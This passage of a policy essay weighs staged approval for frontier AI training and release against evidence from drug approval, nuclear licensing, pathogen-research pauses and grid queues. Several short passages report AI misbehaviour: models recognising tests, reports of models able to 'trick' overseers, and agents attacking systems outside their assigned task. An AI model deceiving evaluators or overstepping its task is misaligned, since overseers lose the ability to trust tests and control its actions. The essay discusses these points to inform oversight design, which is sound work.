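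The main weakness is the assumption that a regulator can learn about harms before people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the case where harms show up only through use. A regulator then learns little by waiting. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 100 a year if it is safe and a net harm of 500 a year if it isn't, with a 20% chance of harm. The first year of use has an expected value of −20. But if that year shows whether the system is harmful, and the developer can withdraw it if so, the second year has an expected value of 80, so trying the system is better than waiting. Gans finds that even if nobody can withdraw a harmful system, a limited rollout may still be best, because it provides some information while limiting the damage.

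Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Both papers could be right, but about different harms. A laboratory can test whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether pupils learn less when they use a chatbot every day. Acemoglu and Lensman mention schools as a place where it may be impossible to reverse course after discovering the harm.

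### What people can learn at each stage of a training run

The evidence improves as a run proceeds, but the developer's ability to go back gets worse.

| Stage | What people can find out | What remains unknown | Can the developer go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data centre security, shutdown procedures, results from smaller models | What the full model will be able to do | Yes |
| During training | Whether the forecasts were right, what saved copies can do | The effect of training still to come | Yes, unless someone has stolen a copy |
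| Internal use | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | How outsiders will misuse it | Mostly, unless it has helped build a successor or attacked other systems |
| Release | Rare failures, actual misuse | Slow effects on work, education and politics | Partly, but not if the files are public |

Security is the easiest thing to check before a run. Inspectors can hire a team to try to break into the data centre and can make staff rehearse a shutdown. The results will still be valid when training starts if nobody changes the system. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An outsider could test the security improvements straight away, but could not judge the model's alignment until the model existed.

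Smaller models provide some information about the full one. As compute increases, the log-perplexity described earlier usually falls along a fairly smooth curve:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the compute, L₀ is the lowest achievable score, and the developer estimates A and α from small runs. Suppose test runs of 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP score 0.40 and 0.32 above L₀, so ten times the compute cuts the gap by a fifth. The full run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP should then score about 0.18 above L₀. The larger test run would cost about $1.4 million at the prices assumed earlier and take seven hours on the developer's chips, so an agency could reasonably ask for it.

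Predicting what the full model will be able to do is much harder. Suppose breaking into a network takes 20 steps and the model has to get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A modest improvement on each step makes an unreliable tool dangerous, and the smaller models may have failed so often that nobody noticed the danger. Pachocki's perplexity limits have the same problem. Officials can therefore predict the score reasonably well from a pre-training review and still not know what the model will be able to do, which is what they most want to know.

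The case for a long wait before training is weaker because officials learn little more by extending the review, and a developer can still delete an unreleased model that turns out badly. Officials do need to be sure that nobody can steal the model and that it can't act outside the data centre during training. Intervening early also makes political sense, since a company that has already spent $417 million will fight hard for permission to use the result.

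### How far to trust the tests

Once the model exists, evaluators can test it directly, but the tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that writes a working program for breaking into a bank clearly has that ability, but if it fails, someone else may still get it to write one with better instructions, more time or additional software.

Rare misbehaviour is also hard to rule out by testing. If evaluators give a model 300 opportunities to misbehave and it never does, they can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time. But a rate of one in 100,000 would still cause 100 incidents a day in a service that handles ten million requests daily. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without misbehaviour, all resembling real use.

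A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Common Dreams reports warnings from industry employees that their newest models are developing the ability to "trick" human overseers. The warnings are not measurements, but they are a reason to rely less on a clean result. The OpenAI internal model described earlier is firmer evidence that tests can miss something important, because its unwanted behaviour was found only in monitored use.

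Testing can itself be dangerous. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked computer systems outside the scope of their assigned task. Evaluators therefore need secure facilities before they give a powerful model a realistic chance to misbehave.

Developers may also game the process. thezvi values the risk reports AI companies publish, which often reveal embarrassing or alarming facts, but doubts that a legal requirement could stop a company from gaming them. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for its real decisions. He also reports that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Officials who get only selected information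 could review a project for months and still learn little.

Most of the waiting should come late in a project, when trustworthy evidence becomes available. A hold is most justified just before a developer publishes a model's files, because evaluators can test the finished model and nobody can recall it after publication. If the developer releases the model through a website instead, a regulator would often learn more from a short review followed by a gradual rollout than from a long review alone, as long as the developer could detect trouble and withdraw the model quickly.

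### Does safety research need the newest models?

A delay could slow safety research if researchers can't study problems that appear only in more capable models. A monitoring method that works on today's models might fail on one that understands how the monitor works, and researchers can't be certain whether it would without such a model to test. If training stopped altogether, researchers would eventually run out of problems they could study directly.

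Amodei replied, as quoted by The Indian Express, that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. He doesn't estimate how much researchers would discover, but his claim is plausible for a limited delay, because people still can't explain much of what existing models do and can study them without training anything larger.

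The objection is stronger against a ban on training than against a hold on using a finished model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, but exempts safety work, so safety researchers can use the model during the hold. The exemption needs policing. Two weeks is too short for most research projects, but it may be long enough to find an obvious flaw.

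Gans points out that a government relying on delay also needs policies to ensure that the learning happens. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to oversee AI now, because they risk bad rules if they act too early and may lose the chance to act if they wait too long. For an approval scheme, that would mean hiring evaluators and giving them computing time before the first application arrives. An agency could also require the developer to spend part of the wait on a specific study, such as testing whether its monitors catch deliberate sabotage, and to hand over the results even if they are bad.

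## Evidence from medicines, reactors and pathogen research

Drug companies, reactor builders and scientists who study dangerous viruses have long needed approval at more than one stage of their work. The records are best for medicines, because registries list thousands of trials and researchers can see which kinds of trials companies run and which they avoid.

### The stages of drug approval

An American company with a new drug tests it on animals and then notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it wants to test it on people. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, the company can begin. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in people who don't have the disease. Phase II and III trials examine whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. The company then sends the FDA a large dossier of results and manufacturing data, and it can't sell the drug until the FDA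 explicitly approves it.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination of compulsory tests and a veto "approval regulation". They point out that most of the cost to the company comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. The veto also gives a drug company good reason not to mislead officials, even between applications, because it earns most from its newest products and will soon need the same officials to approve another one. An AI developer that releases several models a year would be in a similar position.

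The FDA can still order new warnings or remove a drug after approval, and it often asks for further studies, but companies are slow to carry these out once they can sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator that let a developer release a model now and finish the tests later would probably face similar delays, unless it was willing to withdraw the model.

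### How long trials steer cancer research

Cancer trials take longer when the patients live longer, because a company usually has to show that its drug improves survival. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used this variation in trial length to test whether delay changes what companies study. For example, a company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early, localised prostate cancer.

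They then matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 groups of patients, defined by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Some trials count in more than one group because they accepted patients at several stages.

| Patients | Share alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Hard to measure, but low | Over 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
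| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
| Cancer is still localised | About 70% | About 6,000 |
| No cancer yet (prevention trials) | Not applicable | Under 500 |

Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher is associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients barely changes the result.

Early cancers might get fewer trials because they are harder to treat or because drugs for them are less profitable. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where the FDA accepts blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. With these measures, called surrogate endpoints, a company can finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. Among these blood cancers, groups with better survival did not have fewer trials. Where patients die quickly, so that a surrogate saves little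 time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. That makes it less likely that blood cancers attract more research just because they are easier to study.

Private companies also responded more strongly to delay than public funders. For each ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6%, and the number of private ones fell by about 4.4 percentage points more. One likely reason is the patent system. An American patent lasts 20 years and companies usually file early, so a long trial uses up years in which they could have sold the drug without competition. Impatient managers and investors could produce the same pattern, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The registry lists a sponsor for about 120 trials that ran longer than 20 years, and essentially all of them had public funding.

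Budish and colleagues roughly estimate from the comparison with blood cancers that one extra year before a drug reaches the market reduces research by 7 to 23%. They also estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because trials for other cancers took longer than those for blood cancers. At $100,000 a year of life, that loss is worth $89 billion, with an error range of $7 billion to $172 billion. They assume that every cancer had a surrogate as good as a blood count. Nobody has found one for many cancers, so the $89 billion is not the cost of needless regulation.

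The study has other weaknesses. It counts trials, not the money spent on them, and about half of the trials don't name a sponsor. Blood cancers also differ from other cancers in many ways besides the length of their trials, and no statistical check can rule out all of them. Still, several separate comparisons agree, including the history of the six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer. Each of those drugs relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

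This is the best evidence available that a long approval process changes which projects people attempt. The delay came mostly from gathering the evidence the FDA wanted, not from a queue at its offices, so hiring more reviewers would not have removed it. AI companies may be even more sensitive to such delays, because in the earlier examples a model loses about half its value in a year.

A surrogate measure can shorten the wait for approval without lowering the standard only if it reliably predicts the outcome it stands in for. Levels of a protein called PSA tend to rise with prostate cancer, yet a drug that lowers PSA may not help anyone live longer. Pachocki's perplexity limits carry the same risk, because a score can track a model's abilities but poorly predict how dangerous it is.

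### First-of-a-kind medical devices

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of each type spent 34% longer in FDA review than those that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. By a rough calculation, a delay of this length costs a company at least 7% of what it spends to bring a new high-risk device to market.

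Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of the implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first one in the 1980s. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code, and these also took longer to approve, although officials had been reviewing defibrillators for years.

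The reviewers seem to have lacked an agreed list of what to ask for. After the FDA published guidance for a type of device, approval times fell by about 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, 5.5 months for other stents, 4.9 months for devices that destroy faulty heart tissue, and 2.8 months for heart valves. Other things may have changed at the same time, and officials can probably write better guidance once they have reviewed a few devices. But the size of the drop suggests that much of the pioneer's wait produced no new information about the device.

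Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. FDAnews, reporting on an earlier version of the study, put their share of pioneers at 6.9% to 17.2% in devices and 36.4% to 54.5% in pharmaceuticals. Stern thinks this fits the idea that delay costs companies more when they have trouble raising money. The comparison between industries is only suggestive, though, because small drug firms and small device firms differ in how they raise money and whom they sell to.

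For AI, this would mean that the first developer to apply with a new kind of model waits while officials work out their questions, and its rivals then benefit from the answers. A regulator may be happy to slow down the leader, but months spent deciding which form to use would be the wrong reason for a delay. Regulators therefore have another reason to publish the tests before anyone applies.

In a newer study, *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers finds that when the FDA relaxes its rules for a whole type of device, more and better new technologies follow, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, with no increase in severe adverse events. According to an earlier summary published by the Cato Institute (2023), patent filings and FDA submissions tripled, relative to comparable devices, after a move from the strictest class to the middle one. These results give some support to cutting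 waiting times. But the FDA chooses which devices to move, presumably those it already considers manageable, so the results don't show what would happen if it stopped reviewing the least understood devices.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* supports more testing in some circumstances. It compares the United States with the European Union, which required less evidence before a device could be sold, and finds that the stricter American tests produced valuable information. In its economic model, American policy is about as strict as it should be, while Europe would gain from more testing. Stern's results don't contradict this, because a test can be worth the delay even if the regulator takes too long to specify its requirements.

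### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications by a set date. The usual target is to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The average could stay above ten months because the FDA can meet its deadline by sending the company a list of problems instead of an approval, and a new review period starts when the company reapplies.

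In 2008 Carpenter, with his colleagues Zucker and Avorn, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the deadlines had made reviewers hurry. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later, which meant that the FDA either withdrew them or added its strongest warning, known as a black box. The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results:

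| | Approved just before the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14% had serious problems | 3% |
| Corrected study, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the ratio between the groups from nearly five to three but barely changed the difference between them. That difference still depends on few drugs, about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second, going by the corrected percentages. If the FDA had persuaded Carpenter to reclassify four of those 13, the first group's rate would have dropped to about 10%.

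A more basic objection is that approval dates were not random. Reviewers can approve an easy application early, but may need until the deadline for one with worrying data. Drugs approved just before the deadline could therefore be riskier even if nobody rushed. If so, drugs approved after the deadline should look at least as risky, but the figures above combine them with the early approvals, so we can't use those figures to test this explanation.

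Despite this finding, review deadlines are useful, because a developer needs to know when it will get an answer, and without a deadline the FDA had been taking almost three years to give one. But setting the same deadline for easy and difficult cases encourages officials to approve a difficult one on the last day. An AI regulator could reduce this pressure by letting reviewers extend the deadline once, if they publish their reasons, and by checking later whether models approved near the deadline cause more trouble. The finding also seems to complicate ControlAI's hope that industry fees would speed up decisions, because the FDA's fees came with the deadlines attached. Those fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008.

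### Would drug-style approval fit frontier AI?

Carpenter and Ezell list what makes the FDA's drug approval workable, look for the same things in AI, and conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet.

| What helps | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule, which stays the same | A model that other people can retrain or connect to new tools |
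| Known companies | Patents and trial records identify them | The largest developers are known, but many companies adapt and deploy models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with known probabilities | Some harms that have never happened |
| Tests that officials can observe | Registered trials, often in regulated hospitals | Tests inside the company, with uneven records |
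| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors rarely deal in unapproved drugs | Large runs need conspicuous data centres, but modifications may not |

The difficulty in the first row affects learning from incidents as well as deciding when a changed model needs a new licence. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If 1,000 companies each modify a model, officials may learn little about the other 999 from an incident at one of them. A regulator could require a new review after large changes, but it would have to define "large", and a small amount of extra training can sometimes undo a safeguard.

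Rejected drugs and rejected models also carry different risks. A drug that never reaches the market usually goes unused, and few people have any reason to steal it, so the FDA has no need to license the invention of a molecule. A rejected model could still be useful to a thief or a hostile government. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should apply to large training runs or to data centres as well as to release.

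Their most serious objection concerns measurement. AI evaluators often have to imagine a harm before they can test for it, while drug reviewers have a good idea of where to look. For instance, many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have spent decades learning how to detect the damage and what it leads to. Banks had a problem similar to the AI evaluators' before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Evaluators who try to provoke a model into misbehaving will also tend to test for the disasters they have already thought of.

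Another statistical difference from drug trials is that copies of an AI model share their flaws, so if one copy responds badly to a certain instruction, every other copy may do the same at about the same time. In a large drug trial, thousands of patients react separately, so a rare side effect usually harms a few of them before it can harm everyone.

Oversight would also need many more people. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and banks file hundreds or thousands of indicators every quarter. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, AI developers had no similar examiners or reporting, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would be a very small start.

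Some features of AI make approval easier. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that a cloud provider or an inspector could notice. The cost also limits the number of developers, and a regulator can get to know five companies much better than 500. Both advantages would weaken if better methods made dangerous models cheap to train. Foreign competition is also a concern, but European drug rules, which were once weaker than American ones, became stricter over time instead of pulling American standards down.

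Carpenter and Ezell don't consider any of these obstacles permanent. The FDA began without a veto over most drugs. A 1906 law let the government act against bad products already on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory only in 1962. Meanwhile scientists learned how to run trials, often because regulators kept asking for them. On this view, the notification and reporting rules in the EU, California and New York could help officials learn enough to run an approval system later.

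They acknowledge that this gradual approach has a weakness, which is that the worst AI harms might be impossible to recover from. The FDA gained its main powers after disasters. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and the following year Congress passed a law requiring review before sale. People who worry about losing control of AI don't expect a second attempt. That is a good reason to start practising on low-stakes gates now, but it doesn't improve the available tests.

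### Shoreham and the two-step reactor licence

American nuclear plants used to need two licences in turn. A power company applied for a construction permit with a preliminary design, spent years building, and then applied for an operating licence with the final design. This let it start building before every detail was settled, but it had spent nearly all of the money by the time it learned whether it could run the plant.

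The Long Island Lighting Company received its construction permit for the Shoreham plant, east of New York City, in 1973. Six years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require detailed plans for protecting people within about ten miles of a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation of its part of Long Island was impossible, and refused to take part in a plan. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county, but the company still finished the plant.

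In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Long Island Lighting Company run tests at its Shoreham nuclear plant at up to 5% of full power. The company got its full licence in April 1989, but it had already agreed to hand Shoreham over to the state for closure. The plant never operated commercially. Design changes, interest, construction problems and new safety rules had raised its cost from an initial estimate of about $70 million to nearly $6 billion, and the company's customers paid for much of it.

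The NRC never refused the Shoreham nuclear plant a licence. The project failed because one requirement changed after construction began, and meeting it depended on local officials who had no duty to help. The low-power tests that the NRC did permit made the reactor radioactive and therefore more expensive to dismantle. An AI developer could face a similar problem, on a smaller scale, if it spent $417 million on an approved training run and the authority then added a new test before release. Unlike Shoreham's owner, the developer would have no captive customers to cover part of the loss.

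The NRC tried to prevent another Shoreham with a combined licence, which it introduced in 1989 and Congress backed with legislation in 1992. The company submits a largely finished design and its emergency plan before it builds. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC checks the results against those requirements before the company loads fuel. Opponents can't reopen the whole case without evidence that the plant fails to meet those requirements.

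The first two reactors built this way are at Vogtle in Georgia. The company applied in 2008, received the licence in February 2012, and had to meet nearly 400 criteria for the first reactor. In August 2022 the NRC agreed that it had met them and, as promised, allowed the reactor to operate. It entered service a year later. Vogtle still finished about seven years late and at more than twice its expected cost, mostly because of construction problems. At the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina, the owners already had combined licences for two reactors but abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

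Companies applied for combined licences for 28 reactors between 2007 and 2009. The NRC approved 14, and only the two at Vogtle have been finished. A review took about four years, but while the applications were pending, American gas prices also collapsed, electricity demand stopped growing, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan made investors more nervous. These numbers therefore don't show how many reactors the wait itself prevented.

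The deadlines are now much shorter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to limit the fees it could collect if it took longer. The best early test is TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, which uses liquid sodium instead of water as coolant. The NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and planned a 27-month safety review. It finished the review in December 2025, after about 18 months, and approved construction in March 2026.

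That is a real improvement, but it provides little evidence of how an 18-month limit affects safety, because the plant isn't due to run until around 2030. TerraPower had also discussed the design with the NRC for years before it applied, and the review period doesn't include that time.

TerraPower also chose the old two-step licence, as have several other developers of new reactor types, because a combined licence requires them to settle details that they would rather work out during construction. A training run is even harder to specify beforehand, since nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. An AI authority could still adopt the more useful part of the combined licence by fixing the tests for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before training starts. It could then add a test later only if the finished model showed an ability that nobody had predicted.

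### The pause on pathogen research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, revealed that they had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to find out which mutations might start a pandemic. Critics feared that such a virus could escape and start one. After several accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, the White House announced in October that it would stop funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS while officials wrote a policy. It asked scientists who already had grants to pause voluntarily.

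The pause lasted until December 2017. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the pause had halted 21 projects. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and the NIH exempted ten of the 21. Five of the ten concerned influenza and five MERS, a disease that had recently emerged in the Middle East. Some of the MERS work was meant to adapt the virus to mice, because scientists needed animals they could infect to test vaccines and treatments.

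That left 11 projects, and public records show what happened to only a few of them. Kawaoka's is the clearest case. After the pause ended, a new health department panel began reviewing experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. In 2018, after a four-year wait, it approved Kawaoka for much the same research, under the same grant that officials had paused in 2014. It also approved a proposal from Fouchier. The public didn't find out about either approval until *Science* reported them in February 2019.

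Other scientists changed or dropped particular experiments to keep the rest of their funding, and some grants ended during the pause. No public list shows how many of the 11 fall into each group. The new panel's records also don't include researchers who never applied. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects, which could mean that few scientists wanted to do this work, that they avoided the review, or that funders sent too few proposals to the panel.

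In 2016 the NIH asked whether the pause covered a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. It decided that the planned experiments could continue, provided that EcoHealth stopped and reported at once if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one modified virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. The condition relied on the people doing the experiment to report that they had exceeded the limit. A checkpoint during a training run would have the same weakness if only the developer ran the tests.

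A broader review policy, published by the Biden administration, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order directing officials to replace it within 120 days. In the meantime, the order suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, and it ended such funding in countries including China and Iran. Its definition covers any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, not only the three kinds of virus covered by the 2014 pause. By July the NIH had told dozens of research teams to suspend work, including some studying tuberculosis. The 120 days ended in September without a replacement policy.

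Both pauses began before officials had decided what evidence would end them. The scientists couldn't shorten the wait by making their experiments safer, because nobody had told them what would be safe enough. A laboratory with long-term funding can survive a wait of unknown length, but a student with three years left on a grant will sensibly study another virus instead.

### When waiting changed the project

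In medicines, the wait clearly changed what people attempted. Companies ran fewer trials of treatments that would take a long time to prove, and almost none of treatments to prevent cancer. The evidence from pathogen research is mixed and comes from very few projects. Kawaoka did his planned work later, while other scientists altered their experiments or moved to different questions, though nobody knows how many would have done so anyway. For reactors, there is no convincing evidence that waiting itself changed which projects were chosen, because gas prices and construction costs had such large effects. The Shoreham project stayed the same from its construction permit to its completion, but the finished plant could not be used.

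The strongest of these effects came much more from the time companies needed to produce the evidence than from the time officials took to read it. If an AI authority can check one kind of model in three weeks but needs two years of observation for another, developers will build more of the first kind, whether or not it is safer.

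## Evidence from electricity grid connection queues

Anyone who wants to connect a large power plant or data centre to the electricity grid has to apply to the grid's operator and wait while engineers study the effects. Researchers can follow thousands of these applications from start to finish, which is rarely possible with other kinds of permit. The queues also affect AI directly, since a site with 100,000 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts (MW) of power.

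### How a power plant gets connected

Berkeley Lab's annual report *Queued Up* (2025) defines the queue as the list of projects going through a series of impact studies, which establish what new equipment the grid needs and who must pay for it. The best-documented American example is PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in parts of the Mid-Atlantic, Midwest and South. *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes the rules PJM used for applications from 2008 to 2020.

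A developer first secured enough land, usually with an option to lease it, and paid a deposit. PJM grouped everyone who applied within the same six months and studied each project up to three times. After each study, the developer had about a month to pay for the next one or leave the queue. The deposits in the table are for a 20 MW project, which was the median size.

| Study | What the developer learns | Deposit | Official time | Average time |
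|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Rough cost of the link to the grid | $12,000 | 3 months | 5 months |
| System impact | Which grid upgrades it must help pay for | $10,000 | 4 months | 11 months |
| Facility | Final design and cost | $50,000 | 6 months | 15 months |

The averages count any wait of more than 36 months as 36. Without that cap, the second study took 15 months on average and the third took 18. Projects that reached their last study had waited 27 months in total. The developer then either signed a contract to pay for the connection or withdrew. Construction usually took less than a year, so many projects spent far longer in the queue than being built.

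The developer pays for its own link to the grid and for any upgrades that the rest of the network needs because of its project. To work out which upgrades are needed, PJM's engineers model the grid as if every project ahead in the queue were already running. If several new projects together overload a line, they split the cost of upgrading it in proportion to how much each contributes.

One withdrawal can force PJM to redo other projects' studies. Suppose a line has 100 MW of spare capacity. Project A, at the front of the queue, needs 80 MW. Projects B and C need 40 MW each, so PJM tells them to split the cost of a $12 million upgrade equally. If C withdraws, A and B still overload the line, and B has to pay the whole $12 million. If A withdraws instead, B and C fit on the existing line and neither pays anything. In both cases B's study is wrong. If B's bill doubles and it withdraws too,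 PJM may have to revise the studies of projects further back.

PJM revised the second study for 22% of projects. However, Johnston and colleagues found no clear average effect of withdrawals on the remaining projects' bills, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on how quickly studies arrived. They could identify every member of the cost-sharing group for only 29% of the projects that shared costs, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, chain reactions of withdrawals don't seem to be the main reason PJM was slow.

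### How much is waiting and how little gets built

American grid connection queues held 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of proposed power plants and storage at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the latest edition of "Queued Up", published in July 2026. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large power station. The total was 10% lower than a year earlier and well below its peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

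Most of the capacity in grid connection queues will never be built. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020. Another 13% was operating, and the remaining 12% was still undecided or unfinished. More than 40% of projects withdraw even after signing a connection contract.

The median project that signed a contract in 2025 had applied well over three years earlier. In the regions with good data, it took more than five years to get from application to operation. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association that wants faster connections, puts the median time in the queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

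Grid operators refuse very few of these projects, but we can't tell from the 13% figure how many failed because of the queue. A power plant also needs planning permission, equipment, lenders and a buyer for its electricity, and many of these projects would have failed even without a queue.

### Why applicants withdraw

Johnston and colleagues collected 7,492 engineering studies by hand, covering all 4,174 requests to connect power plants to PJM's grid from 2008 to 2020. The studies let them compare each developer's decisions with what it had just learned about its project.

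High connection costs drive some projects out. The median bill was $50,000 per MW, but one project in ten faced $400,000 per MW or more, roughly a quarter of the cost of installing a wind or solar farm. At the second study, a bill above $100,000 per MW raised the chance of withdrawal by 17 percentage points. The estimate rises to 23 points when the method accounts for developers choosing expensive locations only for projects that are otherwise very profitable.

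About a third of projects had a bill that high, so these bills explain only about six to eight percentage points of the 47% withdrawal rate at this stage. This rough calculation leaves out developers who were put off by smaller bills, but it suggests that most withdrawals had other causes.

The effect of waiting is harder to see. Withdrawals cluster in the two months after each study, when developers have new information. Between studies, developers leave at a low and fairly constant rate, as contracts expire or local opponents block a site. In the paper's model, each quarter spent waiting for the second study costs about $3,000 per MW, far below the typical connection bill. The greater danger is that something else goes wrong during the wait, which becomes more likely the longer the wait lasts.

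Speculative requests are the hardest to identify, because nobody records whether a developer meant to build. They were cheap to make, since a $12,000 deposit was enough to enter a 20 MW solar farm in the queue, and a farm that size costs about $30 million. A developer that withdrew got back 90% of its deposit, minus the cost of any studies already done.

Even so, PJM's records contain less evidence of speculation than those prices would suggest. Only 9% of requests came from a developer that had already applied at the same site. Developers with several projects in one group completed all or none of them 64% of the time. Two projects with independent 20% chances of completion would have the same outcome 68% of the time, so the 64% figure fits developers judging each project separately better than it fits developers applying for several and building the best. But Johnston and colleagues could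 identify the developer for only 43% of projects, and speculators may be harder to trace than large, established companies.

### Faster studies or higher fees?

A longer queue slows the studies, particularly the third and last one. If a project has 10% more projects ahead of it, its chance of receiving the third study in a given quarter falls by 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for the second study. Congestion probably causes these drops, because PJM decides when studies arrive, and a developer can't speed up its own study by having a more profitable project.

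Johnston and colleagues then built a model in which each developer decides every quarter whether to stay in the queue, based on when it expects the next study and what it expects to pay. They estimated how much developers valued their projects from the developers' reactions to unexpected changes in their bills. They used the model to simulate reforms for projects that applied between 2012 and 2020, letting developers adjust their plans to the new queue.

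| Simulated change | Capacity completed | Average time in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 GW | 30 months |
| Studies 10% more likely to arrive each quarter | 64.8 GW | 29 months |
| Studies 20% more likely to arrive | 69.1 GW | 27 months |
| Studies 50% more likely to arrive | 78.6 GW | 24 months |
| Entry fee of $20,000 per MW, never refunded | 59.9 GW | 30 months |
| The same fee, refunded on completion | 60.5 GW | 30 months |
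| The same fee, with all the money shared among completed projects | 62.1 GW | 30 months |

The largest speed-up raises completed capacity by 31%. Developers barely apply more often, so nearly all of the gain comes from applicants who would otherwise have given up. About a fifth of the gain comes from developers changing their plans because they expect a faster queue. But the share of requested capacity that is completed rises only from 23% to 29%. Waiting therefore stops many viable projects, but most projects that fail would also fail in a much faster queue.

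A fee of $20,000 per MW would not reduce the average wait, even though it would cost the median project $400,000, more than 30 times the old entry deposit. The fee would mainly deter small, marginal projects, which delay few others because they would have left early or needed fewer studies. The most valuable projects stay longest and cause most of the congestion, and they can afford the fee.

This is a reason for caution about tolls like Naor's. A high application fee at an AI agency might drive away university teams and leave the same five large developers in the queue. Hiring reviewers would probably shorten the wait more than the fee would.

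*Beyond Queue Seniority*, an article in Energy Regulation Quarterly, argues that a project's place in line no longer has much to do with its value, because joining was almost free. It proposes giving priority to projects with real customer commitments. Johnston and colleagues find that projects worth more to their developers are more likely to stay in the queue until they reach the front. Both can be right, since a project profitable for its developer may not be the one the grid needs most.

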